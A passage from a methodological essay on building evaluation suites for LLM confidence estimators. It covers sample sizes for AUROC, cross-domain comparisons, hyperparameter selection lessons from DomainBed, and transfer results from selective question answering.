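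The team also needs to control for difficulty. It can sort questions into bands by another model's accuracy and draw the same number from each band in every domain. Using another model avoids selecting questions by the labels the probe has to predict. If one domain has too few easy questions, the team can instead use an easy and a hard dataset in each domain and report their results separately. Yang and colleagues chose datasets of different difficulty in all three of their domains, so switching datasets often changed the difficulty too. One exception was the move from GSM8K to MATH-500 for gpt-oss-20b, which got about 96% of both right.

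Base rates of correct answers can still differ after this. The team can equalise them in the training data by randomly dropping right or wrong answers, so that no probe learns a higher average confidence just because its training questions were easier. Doing the same to the test data leaves the expected AUROC unchanged but changes calibration, so the team should also report calibration on the original test data.

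Quotas within each test set stop one category from dominating. A medical set of 540 questions could have 108 from each of five specialties. That balances the average but is too few to compare specialties, because each specialty would need as many questions as a whole test set.

Setting a separate threshold for each category requires a minimum number of labelled answers in each. Salem and colleagues leave out categories with fewer than 30, which is about the minimum for guaranteeing a single threshold. But their method divides the allowed 5% chance of failure among the categories. With five categories, each gets 1%, and the smallest that could pass has 44 answers, all correct, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01.

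Leaving out whole datasets can also make AUROC impossible to compute, because it needs both classes in the test data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) left out each of 29 datasets in turn to test probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The best probe's average AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.918, but the 0.918 covers only the seven datasets that contained both classes. A suite for confidence estimators should therefore exclude datasets that the answering model gets almost entirely right or wrong.

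### How many wrong answers each test needs

The team should choose the number of test questions from the precision it wants. Suppose it expects AUROCs around 0.70 and wants to measure the difference between two arms to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If the errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has the same standard error as a single AUROC. Rearranging the Hanley-McNeil formula for a base rate of b gives

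questions = (1.96 / 0.05)² × [0.0485 / (1 − b) + 0.0865 / b]

| Base rate | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 415 | 207 | 207 |
| 80% | 540 | 431 | 108 |
| 95% | 1,630 | 1,548 | 81 |
| 3% | 4,500 | 135 | 4,370 |

A minimum of about 110 wrong answers suits most datasets on which the model is right at least 80% of the time. On very hard datasets, the number of right answers is the limiting factor. The correlation is a guess, which the team can replace with an estimate from a small pilot. With no correlation, the team would need twice as many questions, and with a correlation of 0.8, it would need 40% as many.

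Many popular test sets are too small by this standard. Yang and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b gets 95.7% of MATH-500 right, which leaves about 22 wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, the difference between two arms would have a margin of ±0.10. Sampling several answers to each question adds labels but not questions, so it helps less than the larger count suggests.

### Which difference supports which claim

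The next table has invented AUROCs for the finished suite.

| Domain | Format | In-distribution | Same-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Open | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | Multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Medicine | Open | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Medicine | Multiple choice | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Law | Open | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Law | Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
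| Finance | Open | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Finance | Multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The useful comparisons run across each row, because the test questions stay the same:

| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| In-distribution − same-domain | The loss from a new dataset |
| Same-domain − out-of-domain | The benefit of training on the subject |
| In-distribution − out-of-domain | The loss from a new dataset and a new subject together |
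| Out-of-domain − untrained estimator | Whether a trained estimator is worth using in a new domain |

In mathematics, the probe loses little on a new dataset, and training on mathematics adds 0.08 to its score on average. This pattern supports a claim of generalisation within a domain. In medicine, probes trained without medical data do about as well as the same-domain probes, which score 0.68 and 0.70, and medical training helps only on the dataset it came from.

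The probe scores low on law in every arm, even when trained on the test dataset, so more varied training data would probably not help much. In finance, the probe does well without any financial training data, which supports a claim that it transfers to that domain. Comparing the out-of-domain scores for finance and law would be misleading, because legal answers are harder for the probe to judge in every arm.

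A claim about new domains in general is based on only four observations, one per domain. The average drop from in-distribution to out-of-domain performance is 0.105 in mathematics, 0.085 in medicine, and 0.02 each in law and finance. The mean drop is 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.13. Even this interval is too narrow, because the four out-of-domain probes share much of their training data.

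### Choosing settings without the target domain

An estimator has settings besides its learned weights, such as the layer a probe uses, the length of training and the threshold for accepting answers. If researchers choose these settings by how well the estimator performs on the target domain, the test is no longer out-of-domain, even if the estimator never trained on a target question.

Image recognition had this problem earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a suite that compares methods for training image classifiers that work in new domains, such as sketches instead of photographs. They found that many papers did not explain how they chose their settings. DomainBed therefore applied three selection rules to nine methods on seven datasets, which meant training 45,900 networks:

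- Training-domain validation holds back some data from each training domain and picks the settings that do best on it.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains without each training domain in turn, tests on the missing one, and picks the settings with the best average.
- Oracle selection picks the settings that do best on data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark method.

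No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average when all were compared under the same conditions. But using different model-selection rules for different methods could create a large apparent advantage. On Colored MNIST, an artificial set of digits in which the link between image and label changes between domains, ordinary training reached 52.0% accuracy with training-domain validation. Invariant risk minimisation, a specialised method, reached 51.8% with the same rule and 70.2% with oracle selection, which uses data from the target domain. Researchers who tuned their own method on the target domain and the baseline on the training domains could have reported a gain of 18 percentage points.

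*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still describes the standard protocol as leaving out one domain and using 20% of each training domain for validation. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation across target domains as well as the average, since an average can hide a bad failure on one domain.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the exercise for systems that combine video, sound and other inputs. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training. That fits their results on sentiment, where the best method gained one point, but not on motor faults, where accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.2%. Rankings also changed between tasks, and the method that was best at recognising kitchen actions from video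 and sound came last on motor faults.

Choosing a probe's layer on test data has a similar effect. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer no longer appeared better than the output. The same error can affect confidence probes, because the best layer can differ between datasets, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with TriviaQA and GSM8K.

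Papers on confidence estimation mostly avoid the worst version of this mistake. Bhandari and colleagues chose each probe's layer on TriviaQA before testing on HaluEval and PopQA. They considered only layers with a significant result on the TriviaQA test set, which could slightly inflate the TriviaQA score but not the scores on the other two datasets. Yang and colleagues averaged activations over layers because this worked best on the validation sets of all seven datasets. Their out-of-domain probes therefore use a setting chosen partly with target data, although the effect is probably small.

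The best valid rule for confidence estimators is less clear. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy with training-domain validation and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Stacey and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer cross-validation for probes. For Gemma, a middle-layer probe scored only 0.02 higher than a top-layer probe in distribution, but 0.24 higher when both had trained on several datasets from a different task. Validation on data from the training domains would barely distinguish the two layers, but leaving out a training domain might reveal the difference.

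Cross-validation is practical in the four-domain plan. With medicine as the target, the team would also leave out mathematics, law and finance in turn to choose the settings. Leaving out medicine and then law gives the same training data as leaving out law and then medicine, so four domains need only six training sets. Trying 20 settings on each takes 120 fits, which requires little compute for linear probes.

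### Training on one shift to prepare for another

If developers cannot get data from the target domain, they can train the estimator on a different unfamiliar domain, which may help. Kamath, Jia and Liang tested this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), using BERT, an early language model that they trained to answer questions from SQuAD. Their estimator was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest answer probabilities.

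The researchers trained the estimator on 1,600 answers from SQuAD and 1,600 from a second dataset, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and a third dataset. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the second and third datasets from a set of five. The table shows how many questions BERT could answer while getting 80% of those answers right.

| Confidence score | Share of questions answered |
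|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% |
| Estimator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Estimator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

Both estimators had the same amount of training data, so the difference between them, 2.4 points of the total gain of 7.9, comes from the variety of that data. It was larger when the second and third datasets were similar. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use text from web pages, helped on the other, but no dataset helped much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

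Some of the gain came from the estimator telling the datasets apart. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of those in the other datasets, and passage lengths differed greatly between datasets. When the estimator couldn't use passage length, the share of questions answered fell to 51.7%. When the test data came entirely from SQuAD or entirely from the new dataset, the estimator had almost no advantage over BERT's own probability. The method therefore suits a service with mixed traffic better than one that handles a single unfamiliar subject.

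Kamath and colleagues also read a sample of the errors. For estimators trained with NewsQA and tested on TriviaQA, 62% of the apparently overconfident mistakes were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans of text. A transfer suite needs a similar check of its labels.

Later work suggests that varied training helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, training on a range of datasets, including some from the same task as the test, raised the middle-layer probe's score for Llama from 0.26 to 0.46. The untrained score was still better, at 0.57.

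Other researchers have studied how to keep a guarantee when the domain changes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that return a set of answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. When calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another, the standard method missed that rate for some pairs of subjects, and a correction for domain shift largely fixed this. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups changed. Using a separate threshold for each group broke it in none of 500 trials for two models on ARC-Challenge, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

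### Cost, ageing and future use

One objection to such suites is that they take too much work to build. The four-domain plan needs about 1,170 training answers and 540 test answers from each dataset, or roughly 14,000 labelled answers per answering model, about a quarter of what RMCB has. All 12 probes reuse the same answers, so testing another method adds little work. Yang and colleagues needed at most 24 hours on one graphics processor to generate 100 answers to every question in a dataset, and their probes did about as well when trained on ten answers per question. Stacey and colleagues have also released their training and test splits as a software library. Having experts mark open answers in law and medicine remains expensive, even with public code.

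Public datasets also yield fewer wrong answers as answering models improve. MATH-500 gives about 85 wrong answers for Qwen3-8B but 22 for gpt-oss-20b. A suite should therefore set its quotas in wrong answers and replace a dataset when a new model gives fewer than the minimum. New competitions alone don't supply enough questions. The AIME has 30 questions a year, and gpt-oss-20b gets 69% of recent ones right, so the precision in the plan would require about 430 questions, or more than 14 years of competitions. Results on a replacement dataset also can't be compared with older results unless the team scores the same estimators on both datasets at least once.

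The hardest objection is that no list of domains represents future use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests treating domains as random draws, collecting ones that reflect how the system's use tends to change, and reporting a quantile of the error instead of its average. Treating domains as random draws also makes the limits of a small suite easy to calculate. If a new domain is equally likely to fall anywhere when ranked by error with the K tested domains, the chance that its error is higher than all of theirs is 1 / (K + 1). With four tested domains that chance is 20%, and lowering it to 5% takes 19.

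The assumption behind this calculation is hard to defend, because researchers choose domains that have convenient datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that every method for new domains relies on assumptions that nobody can test in advance. They point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons would do best to label a few cartoons. Similarly, a public suite can help a law firm choose between estimators, but to measure the AUROC on its own contracts to within 0.05, the firm would need to mark about 540 of the model's answers if 80% of them are right.
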